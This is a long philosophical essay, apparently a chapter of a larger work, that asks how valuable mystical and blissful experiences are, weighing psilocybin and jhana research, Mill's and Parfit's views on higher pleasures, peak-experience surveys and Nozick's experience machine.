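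A stricter view is that mystical experiences are valuable only for what they reveal or change. Buddhist teachers who treat blissful absorption as a step towards insight come close to this view, and so does Constantin, who welcomes awe when it leads people to understand more. Medical research may soon test whether the change can happen without the experience. According to *Ethical Issues Regarding Nonsubjective Psychedelics as Standard of Care*, researchers are devoting considerable resources to removing the subjective effects of psychedelics. If they could keep the medical benefits, a patient with severe depression might sensibly prefer a drug without those effects.

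Studies disagree on whether frightening psychedelic experiences are linked to greater benefits. *Mystical but not challenging experiences predict symptom improvement after psilocybin* reports that patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder improved more if they had stronger mystical experiences, while frightening experiences did not predict improvement. *Adverse effects of psychedelics* notes that in a survey of bad trips, harder experiences went with larger gains in wellbeing. Neither finding shows that the experience caused the improvement, since a strong response to the drug might produce both.

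If machines could edit the same calm and kindness directly into people's brains, however, planners who held the strict view would have no reason to keep mystical experience for the sake of those changes. Imagine a woman with an hour to live, who can spend it in rapture or under sedation. She has no time left to become kinder, so unless the rapture shows her something true, the strict view implies that it is worth no more than the sedation. That is very hard to believe. It seems more accurate to call these experiences valuable but not fun, and to allow that they are partly valuable in themselves. Planners would then need to provide for fun separately.

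### Who is there to benefit?

In some of these experiences, the self seems to disappear. If this happens to the resident for an hour, it is hard to say who has gained from it.

Sanderson replies that the person never disappears completely. She remains as a witness, which is why she can say afterwards, "I had an ecstatic experience." But a patient can say "I was under anaesthetic" although she witnessed nothing. The resident can also describe what the hour was like, which the patient can't do, and this is better evidence. Her description shows that an experience took place and left traces in her memory, but not that it included any feeling of being someone.

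An experience may be good for someone even if she has no sense of self while having it. A baby can enjoy being warm without any idea of itself as a person, and the warmth is still good for the baby. The resident loses her sense of self for an hour, but she keeps her body and brain, and the hour is still part of her life. A hedonist can count the pleasure as hers, and a desire theorist can point out that she wanted the experience beforehand. Parfit's preference-hedonism is harder to apply, because it depends on what a person prefers *during* the experience, and someone with no sense of self may not prefer anything.

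Losing the self isn't always welcome, though. *Extended difficulties following the use of psychedelic drugs* suggests that whether people welcome it depends on how they appraise what is happening to them, and that the same person might judge it differently at different stages of life. What takes the self's place may also matter. *Self-transcendent experiences as promoters of ecological wellbeing* describes such experiences as both a weakening of the boundary around the self and a feeling of greater connection to other people, nature or even the cosmos. This may be why J. A. Symonds hated his trances, which connected him to nothing, but was sorry to wake from his vision of God under chloroform.

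All of this is easier to accept if the person comes back. Jules Evans, another writer whom Sanderson cites, says that being stuck in the self all the time is exhausting and thinks people sometimes need to let go of it. After an hour by the sea, the resident returns to her friends and her boat, remembers the hour and can decide whether to repeat it. If she asked for her last fifty years to be like that hour, she would never come back to remember them or be glad of them. A hedonist would see only much more pleasure, but anyone who thinks people survive through their memories, plans and attachments has reason to doubt that those fifty years would be hers.

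## How much better are the most intense experiences?

Someone who turned down fifty years of rapture because those years would not be hers might still want an hour of it every day. How much the resident should give up for that hour depends on how much better it is than an ordinary one. Suppose an ordinary pleasant hour is worth one unit and she is awake for sixteen hours a day, so a day without rapture is worth 16 units. She can spend one of those hours in rapture instead.

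| How many times better the hour of rapture is | Value of a day that includes it | Share of that value she loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 6% |
| 10 | 25 | 36% |
| 100 | 115 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 1,015 | 98% |

A civilisation that never discovered rapture would miss little if rapture is only twice as good as ordinary pleasure, but if it is a thousand times as good, a future full of boats, friends and Greek but without rapture would lack almost all the value it could have had.

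The table is based on the assumptions that an hour's value depends only on how it feels and that we can add the values of different hours. Mill and Parfit both held views that cast doubt on the second assumption.

### Better by degree or better in kind

Crisp and Kringelbach (2017), in *Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited*, trace Mill's ranking of pleasures by quality back to Plato's *Republic*, where Socrates calculates that a philosopher king's life is 729 times as pleasant as a tyrant's. They find the mathematics hard to understand. Mill, who offered no number, counted one pleasure as higher in quality than another if people who knew both well would not give it up for any quantity of the other that they were capable of enjoying.

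Intensity alone does not rank a pleasure higher on this test. Cold lemonade on a hot day may be a more intense pleasure than an opera, but Mill would still have ranked the opera higher. He also thought that rapture lasts only moments, or at best hours or days, and that a happy life has a few such moments among many other pleasures. An overwhelming mystical experience might pass his test, but only if people who knew both kinds of pleasure preferred it.

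Few people's preferences seem to be as absolute as the test requires. According to *Recent Critics of Mill's Qualitative Hedonism*, which defends Mill, Michael Hauskeller and Kristin Schaupp object that most people would not give up chocolate or sex even for more reading or opera. Saunders, in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility*, attributes a more modest view to Mill, in which quality and quantity trade off. Someone may prefer one glass of a fine wine to two glasses of a plain one, but not to a whole cellar of the plain one. On this view, pleasures lie on a continuum, with chess above draughts and draughts above the children's game of pushpin.

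The choice between a human life and an oyster's shows why it matters which reading is right. In *Haydn and the Oyster* (Crisp, 1997), the human is the composer Joseph Haydn, who is successful, cheerful and popular and dies at seventy-seven. The oyster feels something like a very drunk person floating in a warm bath. If an hour of Haydn's life is a thousand times as pleasant as an hour of the oyster's, the oyster matches his total pleasure after 77,000 years. If it is a million times as pleasant, that takes 77 million years. Since the oyster can live for any length of time, no finite ratio makes Haydn's life better.

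Saunders thinks the wine comparison helps Mill answer this case. But the answer fails if quality trades against quantity at a fixed rate, because a long enough oyster life would still be better. Extra time in the warm bath must eventually add less and less value.

Parfit poses a similar choice within one human life. He could have a Century of Ecstasy, a hundred years of extremely high quality, or a Drab Eternity, an endless life in which nothing is bad but the only good things are "muzak and potatoes". If every drab day has the same small value, the eternity must eventually be worth more. If a day of ecstasy were worth a million drab days, for example, the drab life would overtake the century after a hundred million years. Parfit would still choose the century. He believes it would be better for him in an essentially qualitative way, so that no amount of muzak and potatoes could be as good.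 Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian who wrote after Mill, had insisted that every difference in quality between pleasures must come down to a difference in quantity.

A series of small exchanges poses a problem for Parfit's view. The resident would probably exchange her century for a thousand years that were only slightly less ecstatic, and might then exchange those for ten thousand years that were slightly less ecstatic again. After enough exchanges, she would be left with muzak and potatoes. To avoid this, she has to refuse an exchange that seems worth making. Parfit admits that the good things in life do not come in quite different categories. Discussing a similar series of changes to a whole society, he suggests refusing the first, in which the world loses Mozart's music. He thinks it would be implausible to wait until the best thing left was a bad performance of Ravel's *Boléro*.

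Parfit's name for the century is also a little misleading. His list of the best things in life includes creative activity, aesthetic experience, relationships between people and whatever else does most to make life worth living. Someone may therefore prefer the century because the drab life has no friends or music in it, without thinking that intense feeling is worth more than any amount of mild feeling. Haydn's life is also far richer than the oyster's in ways other than intensity. We can't learn from either choice how the resident should compare an hour of rapture with an hour of good conversation.

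Neuroscience gives some support to Sidgwick. Crisp and Kringelbach report that food, sex, drugs, music, art and the company of loved ones activate overlapping networks in the brain. They infer that the pleasantness of an opera is probably the same sort of thing as the pleasantness of lemonade, even though the two experiences differ in almost every other way. Such a common currency would help people choose between listening to music and finding food. But thinking might still transform a pleasure into something different in kind, and Crisp and Kringelbach say that neuroscience can't yet settle this. Their list also doesn't include mystical states. If they are right, and their conclusion also holds for mystical states, then the difference in pleasantness between those states and ordinary pleasures is one of degree, and researchers could try to measure it.

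### A survey of best moments

In 2019 Andrés Gómez-Emilsson of the Qualia Research Institute, which studies what conscious experience is like, surveyed people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. He paid them $1.75 each to name the three most pleasurable and three most painful experiences of their lives (*Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain*, 2019). He received 110 responses and removed 13 that bots seemed to have written. Among the remaining 97 people, falling in love came up 42 times as a top pleasure, the birth of children 41 times, marriage 21 times and sex 19 times. Four people named the drug MDMA, two named LSD, and one named the feeling that God exists.

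*The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2023) is based on the same answers, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. A distribution is heavy-tailed if a few extreme cases are many times larger than the typical one. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy hypothesise that the most intense pleasures people can have are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest, and that people can have them often enough for policy-makers to care.

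In the main question, respondents estimated how many times better the best experience was than the second best. The median answer was 2 for both pleasure and pain. Among the 77 clearest answers about pleasure, the middle half ran from 1.5 to 3.5 and the highest was 99. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy left out answers of 100 or more, although including them would have favoured their hypothesis.

They reason that if the top two experiences differ by a factor of two, about six more doublings would give a hundredfold range, since seven doublings make 128. This assumes there are that many doublings further down, which nobody asked about. The gap between a person's best and second-best experiences may be unusually large, just as a town's tallest building may be twice as tall as the next while most of the others are about the same height.

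A hundredfold range would also mean less for the resident than it first appears, because it runs from the mildest pleasure to the most intense. If the mildest pleasure is worth 1, an ordinary happy hour 10 and the best hour 100, rapture is only ten times as good as an ordinary happy hour. According to the table, a life without rapture would lose about a third of its possible value.

People also rated each experience on a slider from 0 to 10. On average they gave their best experience 9.3 and their second best 8.4, which implies that the best was only about 1.1 times as good. Of the people whose answers could be compared, 88% described a higher ratio than their scores implied. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that the top of the slider is compressed, because people use up most of the scale on ordinary pleasures and then have to squeeze the extraordinary ones in between 8 and 10. The survey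 can't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that the slider is roughly accurate and "twice as good" is just a way of saying "clearly better".

Simulations have the same weakness. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy created a thousand imaginary people, drew 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences for each one, and divided the best by the second best. The results resembled the real answers much more closely when the experiences came from a heavy-tailed distribution than when they came from a bell curve. This shows that a bell curve of feelings, accurately reported, would be unlikely to produce such answers. But the simulations did not include exaggeration, and a bell curve of feelings combined with a habit of exaggerating might produce such answers quite easily.

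Gómez-Emilsson acknowledges that the survey wasn't scientifically rigorous. He didn't say whether he meant the best minute of people's lives or the best month, so one person may have compared an orgasm with a marriage. People who thought of a whole marriage were probably judging how important it was as well as how pleasant.

### How wide could the range be?

Pain scales offer some further support. The entomologist Justin Schmidt, who let many species of insect sting him, judged that one harvester ant sting equals ten honeybee stings and one bullet ant sting equals ten harvester ant stings, which makes a bullet ant sting a hundred times as bad as a honeybee sting. People with cluster headaches use a scale on which a 10 is ten times as intense as a 5. If each point multiplies the pain by the same amount, a 10 is about 63 times as intense as a 1. These judgements come from people who have felt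 both ends of the range. But pleasure may have a narrower range than pain, since an injury can kill an animal within minutes and few opportunities are as urgent.

One might expect evolution to have kept both ranges narrow, because if intense feelings use more energy, animals should have feelings only just strong enough to guide their choices. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reply that many good things can occasionally happen at once, so a brain that combines them needs spare capacity. This is a reasonable explanation of why feelings might be able to become more intense than usual, but it doesn't show how much more intense.

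Gómez-Emilsson and Percy argue that the size of the range is more than a matter of labels, even though we could call the best experience 10 or 10,000. They imagine adding pleasure to a person's neutral state in tiny amounts and counting one step each time the person notices a difference. Someone with a wider range of feeling would notice more steps.

The steps may not all be the same size. In 2019 Gómez-Emilsson argued that the stronger a feeling already is, the more it has to grow before anyone notices. If each noticeable step is an increase of 10%, a range from 1 to 100 contains only about 48 steps. The test could therefore show that feelings vary more in one imagined world than in another, but we would need to know the size of each step to say how many times better the last step was than the first.

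### A few hours of love and a few seconds before a seizure

Some people have reported much larger differences than anyone in the survey. In *What I have lived for*, Russell writes that love brought such ecstasy that he would often have given up all the rest of life for "a few hours of this joy". If he had forty years left, with sixteen waking hours a day, he would have been giving up 40 × 365 × 16 = 233,600 hours. If "a few hours" means five, each of them must have been worth at least 233,600 ÷ 5 = 46,720 ordinary hours to him.

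Some of Fyodor Dostoevsky's epileptic seizures began with a moment of bliss. According to *Ecstatic or Mystical Experience through Epilepsy*, he drew on these moments for characters such as Prince Myshkin in *The Idiot*. Gómez-Emilsson attributes to Myshkin the remark that one would gladly give ten years of life, or even all of it, for a few seconds of such bliss. At 16 waking hours a day, ten years contain about 210 million waking seconds. If a few seconds means five, each would have to be worth about 42 million ordinary ones to make the ten-year trade even.

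Modern patients confirm that such seizures exist and can feel extraordinarily good. One, a woman of sixty-four, described an immense joy "above physical sensations" and a feeling of harmony with the whole of life. *Ecstatic Epileptic Seizures* reports that patients struggle to describe the experience, and that some say only that it is like bubbles rising in the head. Many are reluctant to talk about their seizures, so doctors probably hear of fewer cases than there are. After a first seizure, patients can feel fear along with the bliss, because a convulsion may follow. But none of this testimony supports a figure of 42 million.

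The two calculations give a reason for doubt. Dostoevsky's ratio is 900 times Russell's, even though Russell offers four times as many years, because Dostoevsky speaks of seconds and Russell of hours. If people offer "ten years" or "the rest of my life" for an ecstasy of any length, the shortest ecstasies will always seem the best.

Even the length of the experience is uncertain. In the same remark, Myshkin says he doesn't know whether the bliss lasts for seconds, hours or months. If five seconds by the clock felt like an hour, we should arguably divide ten years by an hour, which lowers the ratio from 42 million to 58,400.

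A very high ratio may also reflect how little the person values ordinary life. Suppose an hour of ecstasy is worth 10. If an ordinary hour is worth 5, the ecstasy is twice as good. If the person is so unhappy that good and bad moments almost cancel out, an ordinary hour might be worth 0.001, and the same ecstasy becomes 10,000 times as good. Russell says he also sought love because it relieved a terrible loneliness. In a world without loneliness, the ecstasy could be just as wonderful and the ratio much smaller.

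Neither of them made the exchange, and Russell had no way to make it. A person in love may sincerely feel that nothing else matters, and feel differently the next morning. Even someone who would make the exchange may not be multiplying hours by pleasure. Parfit would choose one excellent century over an endless life of muzak and potatoes, but we can't calculate from this how much better the century is, because he denies that the value of the drab days adds up in the way the calculation requires.

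### Clergy on psilocybin

Researchers who give people psilocybin know when the experience will happen, so they can question them before and after it. *Effects of Psilocybin on Religious and Spiritual Attitudes and Behaviors in Clergy* (Griffiths, Jesse and colleagues, 2025) studied clergy from several major religions who had never taken a psychedelic. They come closer than most people to Mill's competent judges, because many had presumably spent years in prayer and had other spiritual experiences to compare with the drug's.

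Technology Networks' *Psilocybin Enhances Religious Practices in Clergy* reports that 96% of the clergy ranked at least one of their sessions among the five most spiritually significant experiences of their lives, a figure the writer Michael Pollan also gives. It reports that 92% ranked a session among their five most profoundly sacred experiences, 83% among the five most psychologically insightful, and 79% among the five most psychologically meaningful. Almost half called the experience the most profound of their lives, according to Nautilus' *Clergy Blown Away by Psilocybin*. Pollan adds that 79% of those who had two sessions said the experience had enriched their prayer, their work and their sense of the sacred in daily life.

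The sample was small. Religion News Service says the 96% is out of 24 participants, which would be 23 people, while Nautilus says 33 took part. The percentages all match whole numbers out of 24, and 96% is impossible with 33. If 33 people began and only 24 answered this question, the other nine may have been less impressed. In the worst case, 23 out of 33 would have ranked a session in their top five, or 70%, which is still striking.

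Publication of the study was long delayed, apparently because of a dispute over how it had been carried out and the illness and death of its lead author, Roland Griffiths, according to Religion News Service. Whatever the merits of that dispute, the design has clear limits. Hedrih (2025), in *Religious leaders become more effective after two supported psilocybin sessions*, explains that the comparison group consisted of clergy who had not yet received the drug, so all the participants knew whether they had taken it. People who volunteer for such a study are likely to be curious about the drug and to hope for something profound, and weeks of anticipation may raise those hopes further.

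A waiting group can show that people's attitudes change more after psilocybin than without it, but it can't help with the top-five rankings, because someone who hasn't had a session can't rank it. A better comparison would be with clergy who spent as long preparing for something else they expected to be profound, such as a long silent retreat with the same guides.

Even if the rankings are completely accurate, they give only an order. An experience that ranks first might be a hundred times as good as the second, or 1% better. Suppose a rabbi's five most significant experiences before the study would have scored 90, 89, 88, 87 and 86. A session would enter the top five whether it scored 87.5 or 10,000.

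The rankings also cover meaning, insight and sacredness, which are different from pleasure. In the survey of bad mushroom trips, some people reported lasting benefits from an experience that was terrible at the time. A single event can also be both deeply meaningful and very painful. Among Gómez-Emilsson's respondents, the birth of children was the second most common top pleasure, while childbirth was the second most common top pain, with 16 mentions. A mother could truthfully say that the day her daughter was born was the most meaningful of her life and that she spent most of it in agony.

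Someone who thinks meaning is valuable in itself can still take the rankings as evidence that psilocybin sessions are among the best things in many people's lives, but a hedonist would first need to know how the sessions felt. For both, the results justify giving more people a safe chance to have such experiences, but not the claim that a future without psilocybin would lose 98% of its value.

Gómez-Emilsson suggests that 100 micrograms of LSD may make experience only 50% more intense than everyday life, and that 300 micrograms may make it about ten times as intense. People he asked about 5-MeO-DMT, a more powerful psychedelic, usually said that a strong dose gave them at least a hundred times the normal intensity or amount of consciousness. He grants that there are many reasons to be sceptical. The figures also don't show how good the experiences were, since terror can be as intense as joy.

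### What jhana could add

Jhana, the blissful absorption that some Buddhist meditators reach, avoids several of these problems. It requires no drug, and a practised meditator can return to it. In a description that Gómez-Emilsson quotes, pleasant sensations such as goose bumps grow stronger until they explode into ecstasy, and any pain in the legs or knees disappears. This is the first of eight or nine levels. He describes the bliss of the later levels as more refined and further removed from everyday pleasures, so ranking the levels by the strength of the sensations alone might put them in the wrong order.

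The loss of pain suggests that jhana can overpower something normally hard to ignore. But many people also stop noticing a sore knee during an exciting film, so this can't establish that jhana is a hundred times better than a good meal. Gómez-Emilsson argues that people in an ordinary state of mind are bound to doubt such claims because they lack the ingredients to imagine the bliss. He may be right, but his argument would apply equally whether jhana were five or five thousand times better.

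Gómez-Emilsson and Percy find personal accounts and brain scans of jhana promising because jhana is easier to repeat than other peak experiences. People can become parents only a few times, and a promotion delights them partly because they worked for it for years. A scan can show whether a meditator's brain responds as it does to other pleasures, which helps to check that the meditator isn't just repeating what a teacher said. A scan can't by itself show how many times more pleasant one experience is than another, because a signal that is twice as strong need not mean twice as much pleasure.

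### Measuring the difference

A better study would first have to deal with the unreliability of memory. The runner who forgot within seconds how bad his uphill run had felt would have been a poor judge of it a year later. People also forget the emotion in bad memories faster than in good ones, and they reshape the past to fit the story they tell about their lives. Researchers could instead prompt people at random moments to record how they feel, but they might have to do so for years before capturing a peak experience, and someone in ecstasy is unlikely to stop to respond.

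Jhana makes this comparison easier because researchers can arrange to be present when it happens. They could ask experienced meditators to rate the state's pleasantness and meaning separately, immediately after leaving it, and to rate that day's meals, music and conversations in the same way. They could also ask everyone to judge ratios with known answers, such as how many times heavier one bag is than another, to find out who tends to exaggerate.

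Ratings alone would not settle the dispute about the slider, so the meditators should also make choices. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose asking people how many fairly pleasant days they would swap for bland ones to gain one of the best days they could imagine. A stricter version would use short, fixed periods and real consequences. Suppose a meditator could have five more minutes of jhana today by sleeping through three pleasant hours tomorrow. If she accepts, and adding up minutes makes sense, a minute of jhana is worth at least 36 ordinary pleasant minutes to her. Researchers could then increase the hours she must sleep through until she refused.

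They would need to make the offer at different times, since she might give up far more time just after the bliss than on a busy day. They would also have to vary the lengths. If she would give up three hours for five minutes of jhana and only the same three hours for fifty minutes, her choices would not show a steady rate of exchange, and the calculations about Russell and Dostoevsky would fail for the same reason. They would also need to include people who had tried jhana and not cared for it, because they could learn little about everyone else from devoted meditators alone.

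If different methods drew consistent answers from many people, we would know roughly how much better the best repeatable states are than ordinary life. There might well be no single number, though. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy note that people seem to differ in how strongly they can feel, and that training or medicines may change this. If an hour of rapture is worth three ordinary hours to one person and three hundred to another, planning the same century for both would be badly wrong for at least one of them.

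## Does it matter whether the experience is of something real?

Someone who values an hour of rapture as much as three hundred ordinary hours may still want to know whether it showed her anything true. Von Meysenbug felt at one with everything as she knelt by the ocean. Even if nothing outside her mind corresponded to that feeling, a hedonist would say she lost nothing, because the hour felt the same either way. Robert Nozick's experience machine is the best-known challenge to that answer.

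### The machine and the argument

*Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017) quotes Nozick's original version, in which "superduper neuropsychologists" stimulate a person's brain so that it seems to her that she is writing a great novel or making a friend, while she is actually floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. Nozick rewrote the case in 1989 to rule out some irrelevant reasons for refusing, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* prints the new version. In it, the user plugs in for life and forgets that she did, so she never suspects that her triumphs are fake. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay out.

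The argument against hedonism has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If only the way experiences feel makes a life go well for the person living it, anyone who would feel better in the machine would be better off there.
2. An ordinary person would feel better in the machine.
3. An ordinary person would not be better off there.
4. So something besides the way experiences feel makes a life go well.

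The third premise is the controversial one, and philosophers usually support it by pointing out that most people would refuse to plug in. Their refusal doesn't prove the premise, just as most people's desire to be rich doesn't prove that wealth is good in itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, which is that so many people care about reality for its own sake because it is valuable. The argument fails if something else explains their refusal better.

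Nozick's own explanation, according to the online notes *Experience machine*, was that people want to do things, to be a certain sort of person, and to stay open to contact with a deeper reality. He also considered machines that would change people's characters or bring about any result they wanted, and found them disturbing because they would live people's lives for them. The resident of a post-instrumental world already has something close to the machine that brings about any result.

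Some philosophers doubt that the user of an experience machine would survive as the same person. Christopher Belshaw points out that an ordinary person who suddenly seemed to rival Proust would find it odd. To make the experience convincing, the machine would have to erase so much of her memory that the person enjoying the fame might no longer be her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the thought experiment implicitly assumes she survives. That assumption saves the argument, but someone offered an actual machine would still have reason to worry about whether she would survive.

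### People who learn that they are already inside

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) reports giving Nozick's original case to 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students, of whom 66 (84%) chose reality. But they were all choosing whether to leave the life they had. In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, de Brigard (2010) reversed the choice. As The Chronicle of Higher Education retells his scenario, a man explains that, because of a mix-up, your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged.

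De Brigard asked undergraduates who had never studied philosophy whether they would stay plugged in or return to reality, with 24 in each group. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 54% chose to return. So did 13% of those told they were really in a maximum security prison in West Virginia, and 50% of those told they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco. The 13% figure is sometimes presented as the general result, but it comes only from the prison version, in which staying plugged in was also far more pleasant than returning.

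De Brigard concludes that people dislike leaving the life they know, whether it is real or virtual. Status quo bias is an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes two standard examples. In one, researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and only about 10% accepted a free swap. In the other, researchers offered electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of those with reliable, expensive power preferred what they had, as did 58% of those with cheap, unreliable power. Only 6% of each group wanted what the other group had.

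The Monaco result is the best evidence that something similar happens with the machine. The life outside was both real and luxurious, so nearly everyone should have left if they cared only about pleasure and reality, but half chose to stay. Status quo bias can't be the whole explanation, though. If people preferred whatever life they had, about 84% of those told nothing about life outside should have stayed in the machine, and only 46% did. The rest would have given up a familiar life for a reality they knew nothing about. This comparison is rough, because with 24 people in a group, the true figure could easily be twenty points higher or lower.

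The philosopher Basil Smith doubts that the people who stayed were irrational. Leaving the machine would mean losing their friends, partners and homes, and it is reasonable to want to keep them. Weijers replies that this supports hedonism, because the friends are simulated, so people who want to keep them must care about the experience of friendship. That would follow if everyone understood that the simulated friends had no minds. But the scenario, as the Chronicle retells it, doesn't say so, and some students may have thought they would be abandoning people who could miss them.

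Smith also thinks that no survey can test the thought experiment, since nobody filling in a questionnaire really faces the choice. This is a good reason not to use the surveys to predict what people would do. But the argument against hedonism depends on what people judge to be good for them, and they may judge that better when they aren't frightened by a real choice.

### What would be best for Boris?

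To reduce the bias, Weijers asked some students to choose for themselves, and others to decide what would be best for a friend, a cousin or a stranger. In the version he considered least biased, a stranger called Boris has just learned that he has spent half his life in an experience machine, where he had nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences. He must choose between the machine and reality for good, and he won't remember choosing. Weijers told the students to ignore Boris's family and assume the machine worked perfectly. About 55% of the 77 students thought the machine would be better for Boris, compared with the 16% who would have entered Nozick's machine themselves.

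In slides for a talk, *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributed 16 points of the gap of about 40 to removing distractions from Nozick's story, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to giving the stranger a life already split between the machine and reality. Since people may be less attached to a stranger's present life than to their own, status quo bias could account for 12 to 24 of the 40 points.

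A third of the students who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons that the story had ruled out, such as the risk that the machine would break down. When Guido Löhr tested philosophers, 46% of those who chose reality gave reasons of this kind or imagined things that weren't in the story, compared with 39% of non-philosophers. One philosopher, for example, objected that his girlfriend would be sad. The philosophers' answers to different versions of the case were only slightly more consistent than other people's.

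These results are compatible with people valuing reality. Although Boris's life would be vastly more enjoyable in the machine, 45% of the students thought he should choose reality. Those who chose the machine for him may also have valued reality, but less than the extra pleasure. To find out, Rowland asked 81 people recruited online what Boris should choose if he would be equally happy either way, and 73 of them (90%) said the real life.

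The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this survey badly flawed because it didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. If most people had been indifferent, they should also have split roughly evenly, with about 40 choosing each life. A better objection is that Boris's real life was just as pleasant as his life in the machine, so even someone who was 95% sure that only pleasure matters should choose the real life, in case she was wrong. Rowland's survey therefore shows that people give reality some weight, and Weijers's shows that many would give it up for enough pleasure. Researchers could measure how much weight people give it by making Boris's life in the machine happier in small steps and recording when each person changed their mind.

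People object much less to extra pleasure when it leaves the world around them as it is. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29% would accept an experience machine but 53% would take an "experience pill". Someone who has taken the pill still sees her real friends and enjoys their company more. This is encouraging for Pearce, whose gradients of bliss are much more like the pill than the machine. Hedonium had far less support in a survey by K. Inglis at a Chinese university. She described a world in which every sentient being is plugged into a machine that gives constant, heroin-like pleasure and no virtual world. Only 5.3% called it a good future that we should try to bring about, though some may have pictured addicts or assumed that the users would get bored.

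A recent series of studies gives hedonists more support. Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being*, found that when people judge whether someone is "happy", "doing well" or has a "good life", the person's state of mind affects their answers far more than outside conditions do. But people can judge a life mostly by how it feels and still care somewhat whether it is what it seems.

Status quo bias also can't explain judgements in which nobody has to give anything up. The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagined a businessman who dies happy, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, though they have all been deceiving him for their own gain. Most people think a man with the same feelings and a loving family had a better life. Weijers accepts that this case seems free of the bias. A hedonist can say we are condemning the deceivers and mistaking that for a judgement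 about how well the man's life went. That may explain part of the reaction, but many people would also pity the man.

### Mystical experience and comforting delusions

The question is more pressing for mystical experiences than for most pleasures. A swim can be good without revealing anything. But James counted a state as mystical only if it seemed to give knowledge, so a person who values the state for that knowledge may be wrong to think she has gained any. Nozick mentioned psychedelic drug enthusiasts and followers of religious traditions as people who care deeply about reality. Both groups believe they are getting closer to it.

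An experience that came from a drug could still be of something real, since every experience depends on the brain, even seeing a tree. But people stop seeing a tree if someone cuts it down, whereas psilocybin can, as far as anyone can tell, produce a sense of God's presence whether or not God exists. The drug therefore gives a person a reason to doubt what she seemed to learn, though it doesn't prove her wrong. A believer might say that it opened her mind to something that was already there.

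The worry becomes serious in medicine. Suppose a dying woman takes psilocybin, becomes convinced that her consciousness will survive her body, and loses her fear of dying. If she is mistaken, her doctors have comforted her with a delusion. In *Philosophy of Psychedelics* (2021), the philosopher Chris Letheby answers this objection while assuming, for the sake of argument, that the universe is purely physical. He argues that most of the benefit comes from loosening a person's fixed sense of who she is, and need not depend on beliefs about God or an afterlife. A patient who has believed for years that she is worthless may discover that this is only one way of seeing herself, and that she can turn her attention to other people and the world around her. What she learns about her own mind is true even if nothing supernatural exists.

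Researchers could test the reply by following patients whose beliefs about the universe didn't change. If they recovered as well as the rest, the benefit wouldn't depend on changing those beliefs. The answer might vary with the problem being treated. A depressed patient could recover without changing her beliefs, but someone who lost her fear of death because she came to expect to survive it might become afraid again if she stopped believing that.

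Letheby's reply is much less helpful to someone who wants mystical experience because she thinks it is contact with God. She would be disappointed to learn only that her sense of self is flexible. Aquinas's miser might enjoy convincing counterfeits as much as real money, but he would still be poor. On this view, a perfect imitation of the sight of God has little value and may do harm, because people content with it have no reason to keep looking. The clergy who ranked a psilocybin session among the most sacred experiences of their lives were reporting how sacred it felt, which can't settle whether it was contact with God.

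James thought that people who have had a mystical experience are entitled to trust it, but that nobody else has a duty to believe them. This view would suit a society with both believers and sceptics. Such a society could let people seek mystical experiences, as long as it told them how the experiences were produced and left them able to doubt them afterwards. Using a machine to make everyone certain of God would not help believers either, because certainty that a machine can produce is not evidence that God exists.

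### Feelings of meaning made to order

*Yes, we can! But should we?* (2026) imagines a device that could recreate someone's first bite of a Twinkie, an American sponge cake, at age four. The device might reproduce the flavour exactly and still miss what made the bite extraordinary. Each attempt might also change the memory the person uses to judge the next one. The paper compares this to Nozick's machine: a person who wants to achieve something may not get what she was pursuing from the feeling alone or the result alone.

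A device of this kind might also make anything seem deeply significant, and that feeling can be mistaken. The resident can't be wrong in simply enjoying her tea, but if she feels that her teacup is the most important object in the universe, she is wrong, however wonderful the feeling is. The people in James's examples who breathed nitrous oxide made a similar mistake about their own words.

A manufactured feeling can still be accurate. Suppose an exhausted mother looks at her daughter and feels nothing. Her daughter matters enormously, so the numbness is misleading, and a device that restored the feeling would give her a truer sense of how much her daughter matters. But the same device could make her feel the same way about a teacup. Once she can produce the feeling at will, she can no longer use it to find out what matters. She has to decide that by other means before she uses the device,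 if she uses it at all.

This is also the difference between a manufactured feeling of purpose and an artificial purpose like Ben's. Anna will be sad if he doesn't climb Everest, so he is right that the climb matters to her. If someone had instead altered his brain to make climbing feel important, he could be as wrong as Taylor's happy Sisyphus. Someone who wants a meaningful life usually wants more than the feeling of having one. A hedonist may say that Ben would be just as well off, since the feeling is pleasant either way, but that defends the feeling as a pleasure.

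### What a shared virtual world could supply

"Reality" covers several things that people might miss in Nozick's machine. They may want their beliefs to be true, they may want the people around them to be real, and they may want what they do to have effects that last. Virtual worlds vary in how much of this they can offer:

| | True beliefs about where she is | Real other people | Effects that last |
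|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's machine | No | No | Only on her own mind |
| A private virtual world that she knows is virtual | Yes | No | Only on her own mind, including what she learns |
| A shared virtual world that she knows is virtual | Yes | Yes | Yes, while the computers keep running |

The philosopher David Chalmers describes a world of the last kind in *Reality+* (2022). *The Virtual Society* (Rodley 2025) compares it with Nozick's machine. In Chalmers's world, people enter together, know that they are in a simulation and can leave whenever they like. Nobody has scripted what will happen, so a person can be truly brave or kind there. Chalmers adds that virtual objects are themselves real, but Rodley tries to defend life in such a world without relying on that claim. This seems wise, because most of the benefits don't depend on it. A resident who knows that a mountain is virtual isn't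 deceived, whether or not the mountain counts as real.

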